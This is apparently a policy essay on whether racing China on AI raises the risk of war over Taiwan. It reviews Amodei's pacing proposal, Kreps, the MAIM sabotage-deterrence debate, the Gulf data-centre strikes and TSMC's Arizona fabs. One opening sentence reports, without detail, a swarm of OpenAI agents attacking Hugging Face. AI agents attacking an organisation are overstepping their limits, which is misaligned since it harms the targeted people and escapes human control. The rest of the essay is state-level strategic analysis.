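In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to accept embedded outside evaluators, democracies to limit the pace together, and their governments then to seek coordination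 with authoritarian states.

He still wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). His new position addresses the danger of losing control of AI much better than the danger of war. If both countries slowed down and the gap stayed the same, Beijing would have more time before American dominance but would still expect it.

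### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates what the United States would do with its lead after winning the race. Gwern grants that America would probably get AGI first, by a year or perhaps two, but adds that China would then know AGI was possible, could copy much of the work, and would have every reason to hurry.

The question is fair, because Anthropic hopes for a lead of about that length. In May 2026 it said that closing gaps in American policy might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

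Gwern suggests several things a winner might do, and each would affect Taiwan differently:

| What the United States does with its lead | Likely effect on Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Hacks Chinese AI projects to hold them back | China may retaliate in the strait, where its forces are best prepared |
| Gets rival AGI banned and enforces the ban with air strikes | War with China, which would probably include Taiwan |
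| Shares or licenses AGI to China | Less reason for China to attack, but the lead ends |
| Enjoys the economic growth and does nothing else | China catches up, and the dispute is no closer to a settlement |

Gwern doubts that governments would choose the drastic options. In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs and could in theory have used them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It did not, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Gwern also rejects asking the AGI for a plan, because the plans that would work might be the ones the government had already refused to carry out.

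An advocate might reply that AI's ability to improve itself would make the lead permanent. That would answer Gwern, but it would also give Beijing a strong reason to attack before that happened. A lead of a year or two would frighten China less, because China could expect to catch up, but a lead that short could not settle Taiwan's future.

Amodei's September essay implies a better answer, which is to use the lead as time for safety research. He told ChinaTalk that two evenly matched countries would both keep pushing the technology forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger. A country that is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing its models without falling behind. Using a lead this way does not threaten China, but it requires only enough of a lead to cover the testing, which is well short of one "as large as possible."

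LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes aiming for the United States and China to obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the present balance of power and reduce the risk of conflict. This would remove the fear of domination but would not settle the dispute over Taiwan, and both governments would have to give up the chance of winning.

### Shortening the uncertain years

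Sarah Kreps thinks speed could make the world safer. Her chapter in Kreps et al. starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another that cannot tell defence from attack. AI makes this worse because outsiders find it hard to observe. She thinks long uncertainty led the superpowers to stumble into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba in the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962.

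AGI might then help by forecasting the consequences of a crisis. One of her examples is a system that traces the domestic effects of a blockade. If Beijing and Washington used similar forecasts, they might be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on how far away AGI is. She assumes 15 to 30 years, but most people who want to race expect it much sooner. In the earlier illustration, racing raised the yearly chance of war from 0.3% to 0.5%. At those rates, shortening the uncertain period from 20 years to 10 would lower the total risk of war from 5.8% to 4.9%, but shortening it from three years to two would raise the risk from 0.9% to 1.0%. On these numbers, an advocate who expects AGI in three years cannot use her argument.

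Uncertainty was also only part of the problem in the Cold War. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for a large American lead in nuclear weapons, and knowing exactly who was ahead would not have removed that motive. Much of the uncertainty over Taiwan is deliberate, since Washington refuses to say whether it would fight. An AGI could estimate what a blockade would do to China's economy, but it could not tell Xi what the next American president would decide.

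Kreps also assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and records of computing power. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. So she supports developing AGI quickly and openly, which is different from racing to beat China. Her argument doesn't support export controls meant to widen the gap, but it does support letting rivals see signs of progress, such as a project's energy use, which she thinks would not require intrusive inspection.

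### Restraint would only help China

Another reply is that slowing down would make America weaker without making anyone safer, because China would carry on. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". According to a LawAI commentary that criticises the argument, its advocates reason that China seemed able to match the best American AI after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so America can win only by racing harder, and losing would be a catastrophe.

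There is some evidence for this. China has narrowed the gap despite American export controls, and Xi is spending heavily to make the country self-sufficient in AI, according to NDTV. An American slowdown would not stop that spending.

But the speed of China's AI progress probably depends partly on America's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind by smuggling chips and copying American advances, then using AI more widely in robots, drones and weapons. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many companies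 use distillation. If the agencies are right, slower progress by American developers would give China less to copy.

A made-up example shows how much room this could leave. American AI improves by 10 points a year and China's own research adds only 4, but copying keeps Chinese AI from falling more than 10 points behind.

| American pace | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| 10 points a year | Stays at 10 points, or one year |
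| 5 points a year | Stays at 10 points, now worth two years |
| 3 points a year | China catches up in 10 years |
| No progress | China catches up in two and a half years |

If China's own research added 9 points a year, slowing to 5 would lose the American lead in two and a half years. How far the United States can safely slow down therefore depends on how much Chinese progress comes from Chinese research, which is hard to measure from outside. Kumari notes that Amodei similarly accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The reply is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to slowing down moderately.

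The claim that China would race anyway also has little bearing on whether it would attack Taiwan. China could race whatever the United States did but attack only if it expected to lose the race. The risk of war therefore depends more on how far behind China expects to be than on whether it is racing.

### Beijing decides for political reasons

The simplest reply is that AI has almost nothing to do with whether China attacks Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao's view supports this, since she thinks Beijing would want unification whatever the economic benefit. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, now put the arrival of superintelligence in the 2030s. If they are right, a war might break out before either government takes AGI seriously, in which case the race could not have caused it.

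This reply is the most convincing because it fits the evidence best. No public source shows a Chinese official linking the timing of an attack to American AI. But the same essay accepts that the timelines overlap and that AI could affect whether and when China invades. The race could therefore have a small effect even if politics is the main cause.

China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to KPBS. Beijing already complains that Washington uses Taiwan to contain it. If Chinese leaders come to see chip controls and support for Taiwan as one policy, the AI race could affect their decisions about Taiwan even if no one in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

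If war comes for purely political reasons, it may come while American AI still depends on Taiwan's fabs. That possibility counts against plans that require an uninterrupted chip supply, though not against AI development itself.

### Why deterrence and provocation go together

Advocates can't easily claim both that an American lead would deter China and that AI plays no part in Beijing's decision. If Chinese leaders ignore AI, an American lead adds almost no risk of frightening them into attacking, but it doesn't deter them either. If they do take AI into account, a lead large enough to make them give up a war they want is also large enough to make them fear what comes next, and that fear could lead them to attack.

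The two effects need not cancel out, because they may come at different times. The table applies the earlier condition to invented numbers and holds Beijing's valuation of Taiwan at 60.

| Stage of the race | Gain from hindering American dominance (*r* × *L*) | China's losses from war (*K*) | Is an attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0 | 100 | No: 60 is less than 100 |
| China expects American dominance, but American forces are no stronger yet | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 100 | Yes: 110 is more than 100 |
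| AI has strengthened American forces, but dominance is incomplete | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 150 | No: 80 is less than 150 |
| The United States is dominant | 0 | 500 | No: 60 is less than 500 |

The danger comes in the second stage, when Beijing fears the future but the United States does not yet have the weapons to deter an attack. China would enter this stage as soon as its leaders believed Aschenbrenner's forecast of decisive superintelligence within a few years. Advocates who want deterrence should therefore try to raise *K* early. In this example, an attack would never be worthwhile if Taiwan's own defences raised China's expected losses from 100 to 115 before Beijing came to fear the race.

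Deterrence and the claim that Beijing decides for political reasons can both hold if Chinese generals respond to American weapons they can see but ignore predictions about superintelligence. In that case, *K* would rise and *L* would stay low. Astral Codex Ten gives some reason to think China behaves this way now, since its leaders would not be so relaxed about being one or two years behind if they believed in superintelligence.

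This combination is fragile, though, because advocates of racing are publicly trying to convince the American government that superintelligence would be decisive. Amodei's September essay calls China "militarily existential", according to a reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials read such essays and respond to them. As the advocates persuade more people in Washington, it becomes harder to assume that Beijing has not heard them.

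### If AI's effects are gradual

A Lowy Institute commentary objects that the word "race" suggests a winner who gains a decisive edge. If AI instead spreads slowly through factories, offices and armies, some of the replies that advocates of racing give to the war argument are stronger than others.

If AI gives no country a decisive advantage, Aschenbrenner's argument does badly, because it depends on one. Prasad and Welch's argument still holds in a weaker form, since they already think the race has no end. A country with better AI would have a stronger economy and better weapons, which would help deter an attack. But falling behind for a year would matter much less, because there would be time to recover and a one-year lead would not make an invasion safe. Their argument therefore supports staying competitive more strongly than it supports moving fast.

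Amodei's coalition would lose most of its power to threaten China. It could still offer access to AI in exchange for cooperation, as countries have long done with other technologies, but China could refuse without fearing for its survival. Kreps's argument would mostly fail too, because there would be no clear arrival of AGI to end the uncertainty, though her case for openness would still hold. The dispute over whether restraint only helps China would become less urgent, because a modest slowdown would give up little but also prevent less harm.

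The political reply gets stronger if American AI never threatens to dominate China, because *r* × *L* then stays small. In the second stage of the table, lowering *L*, China's loss from being dominated, from 1,000 to 100 reduces its total gain from an attack from 110 to 65, well below the 100 it would lose by attacking. A race with gradual effects would probably add very little to the risk of war, as long as Beijing also thought the effects were gradual.

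The best defence against the war argument also weakens the case for racing. An advocate can say that AI will be useful but not decisive, so the risk of provoking China is small. But if there is no decisive advantage to win, the United States can build data centres for ordinary economic reasons, test its models properly and let China keep up in areas with little military value. An advocate who thinks AI will be decisive has a stronger reason to want the lead, but also has to explain how to avoid war in the years when Beijing would fear that lead most.

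## "Superintelligence Strategy": deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Some strategists would use the threat of attack to stop the race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. It argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, and that such threats could keep the peace. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

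### How the threat would work

Under MAIM, each great power deters the others from bidding for AI dominance. The activity that matters most is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI systems doing AI research without human researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists. The United States may be only months ahead of China now, but if machines made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even America's allies would have reason to worry, because a recursion is also a likely way to lose control of AI.

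A rival that wanted to stop such a project could climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
- Covert sabotage: insiders tamper with models, training data or chip plants, or hackers quietly spoil a training run.
- Open cyberattack: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
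- Physical attack: missiles or other weapons destroy data centres, a step the paper considers probably unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities: the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to America's use of force against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

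To maintain this arrangement, governments would have to tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid burying or fortifying them. They would also need to know enough about each other's projects to tell a dangerous one from a data centre that runs chatbots. Later they could add inspections and checks on where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept any of this without strong pressure, but they expect the threat of sabotage to supply it.

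*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, says that Washington might threaten Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American ones if the United States came close to superintelligence.

### Where Taiwan comes in

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses Taiwan mainly as a competitiveness issue, separately from deterrence. It treats American reliance on Taiwanese chips as a serious weakness, warns that the West could lose its lead in AI if China invaded, and recommends investing heavily in chip plants in the United States.

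Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja listed the supply chain for AI hardware among the things that make sabotage feasible, and said powerful states could block it "for months or years". They didn't name Taiwan, but it makes nearly all the leading chips, so a state that wanted to block the supply would have to act against Taiwan.

Beijing has several ways to slow American AI, and they differ in speed and cost:

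| What Beijing could do | When American AI would slow down | Main drawback for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on American data centres | At once, if it works | Companies repair the damage, and Washington may retaliate |
| Inspect cargo ships near Taiwan | Slowly, as chips arrive late | American companies get time to stockpile |
| Blockade Taiwan | Over months | China would lose about 8.9% of its output in a year, on Bloomberg's estimate |
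| Fire missiles at the fabs | Over months, with lasting damage | Peaceful unification becomes much harder |
| Fire missiles at American data centres | At once | Probable war with the United States, and perhaps no way to do it without nuclear weapons |

A cyberattack is the cheapest option, and a government that could launch one would probably try it first. If cyberattacks fail and Beijing still does not dare to strike American soil, Taiwan, which it wants anyway, becomes a more tempting target. Chinese officials could also describe inspections as ordinary customs work inside their own country, which they could not say about an attack on Texas.

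An attack on the chip supply would come too late to enforce MAIM effectively, though. MAIM's red line is an intelligence recursion, and by the time one began, the chips running it would already be in American data centres. Suppose a project needs 32 times its present effective computing power, and its stock of chips doubles every year. If better software also doubles what each chip can do every year, the project takes two and a half years with new chips and five without them. Once a recursion has started, software might instead improve sixteenfold a year. The project would then take one year with new chips and 15 months without them, so cutting them off gains China only three months. The delay would be longer if automated research itself ran short of chips, but still far shorter than if the attack had come earlier.

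So to slow American AI by cutting off chips, Beijing would have to act years before a recursion, against data centre construction that nobody yet considers a bid for dominance. MAIM's defenders do not propose this, and it would change the policy from a response to one dangerous activity into a threat against American AI in general.

The fabs also make a poor target by MAIM's own standards. They are in crowded industrial districts, and they make chips for phones, cars and hospitals as well as for AI. A country that attacked them would harm nearly every country, including itself.

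### How Washington would read it

If China stopped one training run with a cyberattack, its purpose would be fairly clear. A blockade of Taiwan would be harder to interpret because it would look like the start of the annexation that Beijing has promised for decades. Chinese officials could say they only wanted America to stop a particular project, but a government that intended to conquer the island might say the same to buy time. American leaders would have to decide whether stopping the project would end the blockade or just leave them weaker when the invasion came.

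Washington also threatens China over Taiwan. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this as a textbook case of deterrence. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack on the island, the implicit red line is the start of one, and the threat is possible American intervention and severe economic damage. If China attacked Taiwan to enforce its red line on AI, it would cross America's red line on Taiwan. Having to decide whether to defend Taiwan would make it politically much harder for Washington to give way on AI.

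Beijing could try to stay below that line. It might let food, fuel and finished chips through but block weapons and refuse exit visas to TSMC engineers needed at new plants abroad. Chips would still reach America on time, and Washington would have to decide whether to risk a war over these restrictions. This could slow the spread of chipmaking outside Taiwan, but it would do little to stop a recursion already under way. It makes more sense as a way to keep leverage over Washington than as sabotage.

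### Red lines that nobody can see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual assured destruction works because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible and traceable, the victim can almost certainly strike back, and everyone knows this. AI development has no equivalent of a launch. A country could add computing power and automate its research a little at a time, and no single step would look worth a war.

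Jason Ross Arnold examines in more detail how well a government could observe a rival's AI progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and satellites can't see them. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers needed far less computing power than the officials expected. Progress could also come too fast for a government to notice and respond, and it could happen in many laboratories at once. Spying on a rival's progress is also risky because it looks much like stealing its work.

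Arnold worries that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough, which may let the rival become dominant. It could also mistake a harmless project for a breakthrough, sabotage it and start a conflict. A government that fears being sabotaged by mistake has a reason to attack first.

False alarms would be common if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that America is close to a recursion, and that Chinese intelligence would detect a real one 90% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of its warnings would be true, so if Beijing acted on every warning, nearly three-quarters of its attacks would be responses to false alarms.

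Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion by a huge fleet of AI systems is a clear enough red line, and that in most forecasts it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that red lines can be vague and still work, as do laws that require people to behave "reasonably". They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

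They are right that China could misjudge American AI even if no one had written a theory of sabotage. But under MAIM, governments would prepare attacks and treat some of them as legitimate, so a misjudgment would be more likely to lead to one. Their reply about timing also works better for data centres than for Taiwan. Months of warning might be enough to spoil a training run, but a chip cut-off would have to start years ahead, when the evidence would be weakest and false alarms most likely.

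### Whether China would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China's threat of sabotage is credible, because America could deter China from carrying it out. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They could also doubt that sabotage would work, since companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere or underground.

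Hendrycks and Khoja support MAIM by arguing that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If they are right about the grid, the same threat would also protect the power plants that supply American data centres, which would discourage one of the main steps on their own escalation ladder.

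China would then be left with smaller measures, such as theft or hidden interference with training. A defender of MAIM argued in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing a model is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap. This seems right, and theft is the form of MAIM least likely to lead to war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raised a different problem. A country loses its project whether it stops because of a threat or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage, so it may as well keep going.

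In a hypothetical example, ordinary AI is worth 100 to the United States and dominance would be worth 400. If the United States ignores Chinese threats, there is a 75% chance that sabotage stops the project.

| Extra damage that sabotage does | Value of stopping | Expected value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 175 |
| 50 | 100 | 137.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 25 |

Sabotage that stops only the dangerous project does not deter America from trying. The threat works when the damage extends well beyond the project, as it would if America lost access to Taiwan's fabs. If the RAND objection is correct, a Chinese planner who wanted MAIM to work would have a reason to include Taiwan in the threat. This is probably the most worrying thing about the proposal, though none of its defenders intends it.

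Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival. Gradual sabotage would show the rival how worried other countries were. The rival might then choose safer methods of development or move money from research to protection. If it pressed on, everyone would know what it wanted. This claim is weaker than a claim of full deterrence, but more believable.

Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage to prevent it is self-defence. Few governments would call it self-defence to blockade Taiwan, whose people would suffer for decisions made in Washington and California.

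### Three claims and their odds

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, split the argument into three claims and gave each a probability, assuming that America is the leader:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power | about 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
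| If so, the United States backs down | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development in practice. Delaney treats the claims as roughly independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back.

He supports the first claim by citing China's skill at espionage and arguing that superintelligence would probably take months or years to emerge, long enough for Beijing to notice. He also gives two reasons against the claim: disabling every nuclear weapon would be difficult, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can reach superintelligence.

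The second claim depends on how Beijing weighs the threat to its sovereignty against its fear of nuclear escalation and its hope of catching up. A government may run enormous risks to keep its sovereignty, and Delaney thinks few American promises would still bind Washington once nobody could resist it. The possible attacks he lists range from hacking and hired saboteurs to killing researchers, missile strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across America. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

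Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding war than about dominating China, which supports the third claim. China might also offer to slow its own AI in return. But American leaders might think Beijing was bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" have led to nothing. Beijing may therefore need to do something visible to show that it is serious about AI. It already holds military exercises around Taiwan, so it could end up using Taiwan for this purpose.

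Delaney does not work out the probability of a more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and America refuses to back down. By his figures it is 70% × 60% × 40%, or about 17%. Many of those confrontations might lead only to more hacking and better-guarded data centres. If a quarter of them became a war over Taiwan that would not otherwise have happened, the added risk would be about 4.2 percentage points. At $106 billion a point, that is about $445 billion in expected lost output, which applies only if America is heading for superintelligence alone.

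He also considers the reverse connection, saying that attacks on AI infrastructure in America would seem "less outlandish" if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On this view, a war that started for the old political reasons could give China an opportunity to destroy American data centres.

### The data centres in the Gulf

Something like this happened in the Middle East in 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and on 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close to an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

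Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three separate zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of them. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem suffered disruptions. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time, and advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

The strikes were not an example of MAIM, since nobody was trying to stop a superintelligence project and the sites mostly ran ordinary business software, but they settle part of the argument about whether MAIM is feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja say large data centres are hard to hide or protect, and a few drones showed that this was true of buildings Amazon had designed to survive equipment failures. Wildeford and Delaney say operators can move the work elsewhere. Many of Amazon's customers could, but a company training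 one very large model on a single cluster would find that harder.

Iran could not easily bomb data centres in America, so it hit American companies' property in nearby countries that were less able to retaliate. China would have a similar choice, with Taiwan as the nearby target. The damage there would be much worse, because nobody could replace Taiwan's fabs within a year, whereas Amazon's customers could rent computers in Europe.

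The episode is also weak evidence about whether a government at peace would hit a data centre to stop a race, because Iran struck after it was already under attack. It fits Delaney's remark about Taiwan better, since attacks on computing infrastructure come quickly once a war has begun.

### Whether accepted sabotage would spare Taiwan

If Beijing could slow an alarming American AI project by hacking it, and Washington tolerated some hacking, Beijing would have less reason to blockade Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia. They think a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

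If states accepted sabotage, it would also happen more often, and each act could bring retaliation. The United States might respond to a hacked data centre by hitting a Chinese power station during a naval exercise in the Taiwan Strait. Whether the risk of war rises overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that, without MAIM, there is a 20% chance that Beijing becomes alarmed enough to act against American AI, and that one such case in ten leads to an attack on Taiwan. The added risk of war is 2%. Suppose that, with MAIM, Beijing tries sabotage first and it works 70% of the time. The risk of an attack after failed sabotage is then 0.6%. But if MAIM also creates a 50% chance of a long sabotage campaign, and one campaign in fifty leads to war over Taiwan, that adds 1%. The total is 1.6%, lower than the 2% without MAIM. If more than 2.8% of campaigns led to war, MAIM would make a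 war over Taiwan more likely.

Nobody knows how often sabotage would lead to war. States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it, which suggests that the risk from quiet cyberattacks is low. The risk would be higher for attacks that killed people, and higher still if either side had to guess whether an attack was about AI or about Taiwan. MAIM therefore looks safest at the bottom of the escalation ladder and becomes dangerous to Taiwan near the top.

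### What it would mean for chips and data centres

A supporter of MAIM who wanted to avoid endangering Taiwan would keep the easiest targets within China's reach. Delaney suggests that supporters should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could use hackers instead of missiles. But criminals and other governments could use the same security gaps, and a stolen superintelligence might be worse than a sabotaged one. Choosing remote and visible sites is the better part of the idea because it weakens security much less.

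*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND commentators, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would also rely on resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience protects Taiwan only if it covers the chip supply as well as the data centres, so the MAIM paper's advice on domestic chipmaking fits either strategy.

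Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot hope to compete. Export controls strict enough to leave China in the same position would give it the same motive.

The most useful agreement might be a short list of places that neither side would attack. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of them every January, despite several military clashes since. The United States and China could make the same promise about chip plants, wherever they are. Beijing would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a foreign country, so the promise would have to cover types of facility without naming territories. China would give up some leverage but protect its own plants, which are an obvious target for anyone who wants to slow Chinese AI.

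Such a promise would be hard to enforce during a war, and it would not stop a blockade that left the buildings untouched unless it also covered the ships that carry their chips. In peacetime, it would at least make clear to each government that a dispute about data centres should not spread beyond them. The two governments could agree to it without settling what counts as superintelligence or who is ahead.

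## Moving advanced chip production from Taiwan to Arizona

A promise not to attack chip plants would matter less if American AI depended on fewer plants within range of Chinese missiles. TSMC is building plants in Arizona that should eventually reduce this dependence, but most of them will open after 2027, and American companies are ordering AI chips now. If the risk of war is ever a reason to build data centres more slowly, it should be in the years before those plants open.

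### What TSMC is building

TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*. Under the Biden administration the plan grew to three fabs costing $65 billion, with $6.6 billion in federal grants and up to $5 billion in cheap loans. TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. The total is meant to pay for 12 plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

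Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process.

| Arizona plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm | Built, with machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and newer | Under construction, with machines due in September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
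| Fourth fab | 2nm and newer | Site preparation | After the third |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the third fab's machines, and *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, by the Taiwanese journalist 周, gives the 2028 estimate. Focus Taiwan reported in January that TSMC had brought the second fab's mass production forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Trump planned to speak on 4 December at the groundbreaking for a fifth phase, according to *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (The Korea Times, 2026).

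TSMC's Arizona fabs are still behind its fabs in Taiwan. The first can make Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Blackwell, but not the current generation, Rubin, which needs a 3nm process. By the time the second Arizona fab opens, TSMC will have been making 2nm chips in Taiwan for almost two years. The lag would matter less in a war, because American companies cut off from Taiwan would accept slightly older chips.

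Packaging is a bigger problem. A chip made in Arizona that has to go to Taiwan for packaging is as exposed to a blockade as one made in Taiwan. If Arizona could make 3 million AI chips a year but package only 500,000, only 500,000 would be safe from a blockade, and a fourth or fifth fab would not change this. In January TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. In remarks published by SemiWiki, Wei said TSMC's aim is "an independent Gigafab cluster in Arizona", but the cluster will not be independent until it can package the chips it makes. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

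### The 50% target and the trade deal

Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, and cited TSMC's plans as evidence. Those plans make the target look unreachable. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, TSMC will build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, including one in Japan.

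TSMC earns 70% of the revenue from making chips that other firms design. Even if it did a third of its business in America, which is a generous assumption, the United States would have only about 23% of that market. To reach 50%, almost every other contract chipmaker would have to move to America as well. Trump may have been counting differently, for example by including companies that make their own designs, such as Intel. But his term ends in January 2029, and a fab that TSMC begins in December 2026 would open between the end of 2028, if it takes two years, and mid-2030, if it takes three and a half as the first one did.

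In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal covering $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring the rest of the chip supply chain to America. In return, Taiwanese companies get exemptions from possible American chip tariffs. The first $250 billion largely repeats plans that companies had already announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional $100 billion investment into Arizona fabs*. The deal itself seems to have added mostly the tariff threat and the July expansion.

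TSMC set no schedule for that expansion. When asked for one, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation", according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company's worldwide budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so spending $265 billion at that rate would take more than four years, even if all of it went to the expansion. If the annual budget rose to $85 billion and half went to America, it would still take about six years.

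### Why speed favours Taiwan

The sooner American companies want chips, the more they need Taiwan. In October TSMC decided to build another 3nm fab in Tainan, and it expects volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction. The comparison somewhat favors Taiwan, since Tainan already has fabs, suppliers and experienced engineers, while Phoenix was TSMC's first attempt at an advanced fab in the United States. But a customer in a hurry would choose Tainan because of those advantages.

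In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in American chipmaking will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. AI models are improving quickly, and shortages of labour and water limit how fast the American plants can grow.

An invented example shows how dependence can keep growing while new fabs open. The columns count millions of AI chips a year.

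| Year | New chips American AI needs | Made and packaged in the US | From Taiwan | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 2027 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 2028 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| 2029 | 32 | 6 | 26 | 81% |
| 2030 | 40 | 14 | 26 | 65% |
| 2031 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 44% |

Taiwan's share starts to fall in 2028, but the number of chips at risk keeps rising until 2029 and in 2031 is still twice the 2026 figure. A politician could truthfully say in 2029 that America had become less dependent on Taiwan, even though a blockade would then cut off 26 million chips a year, up from 10 million.

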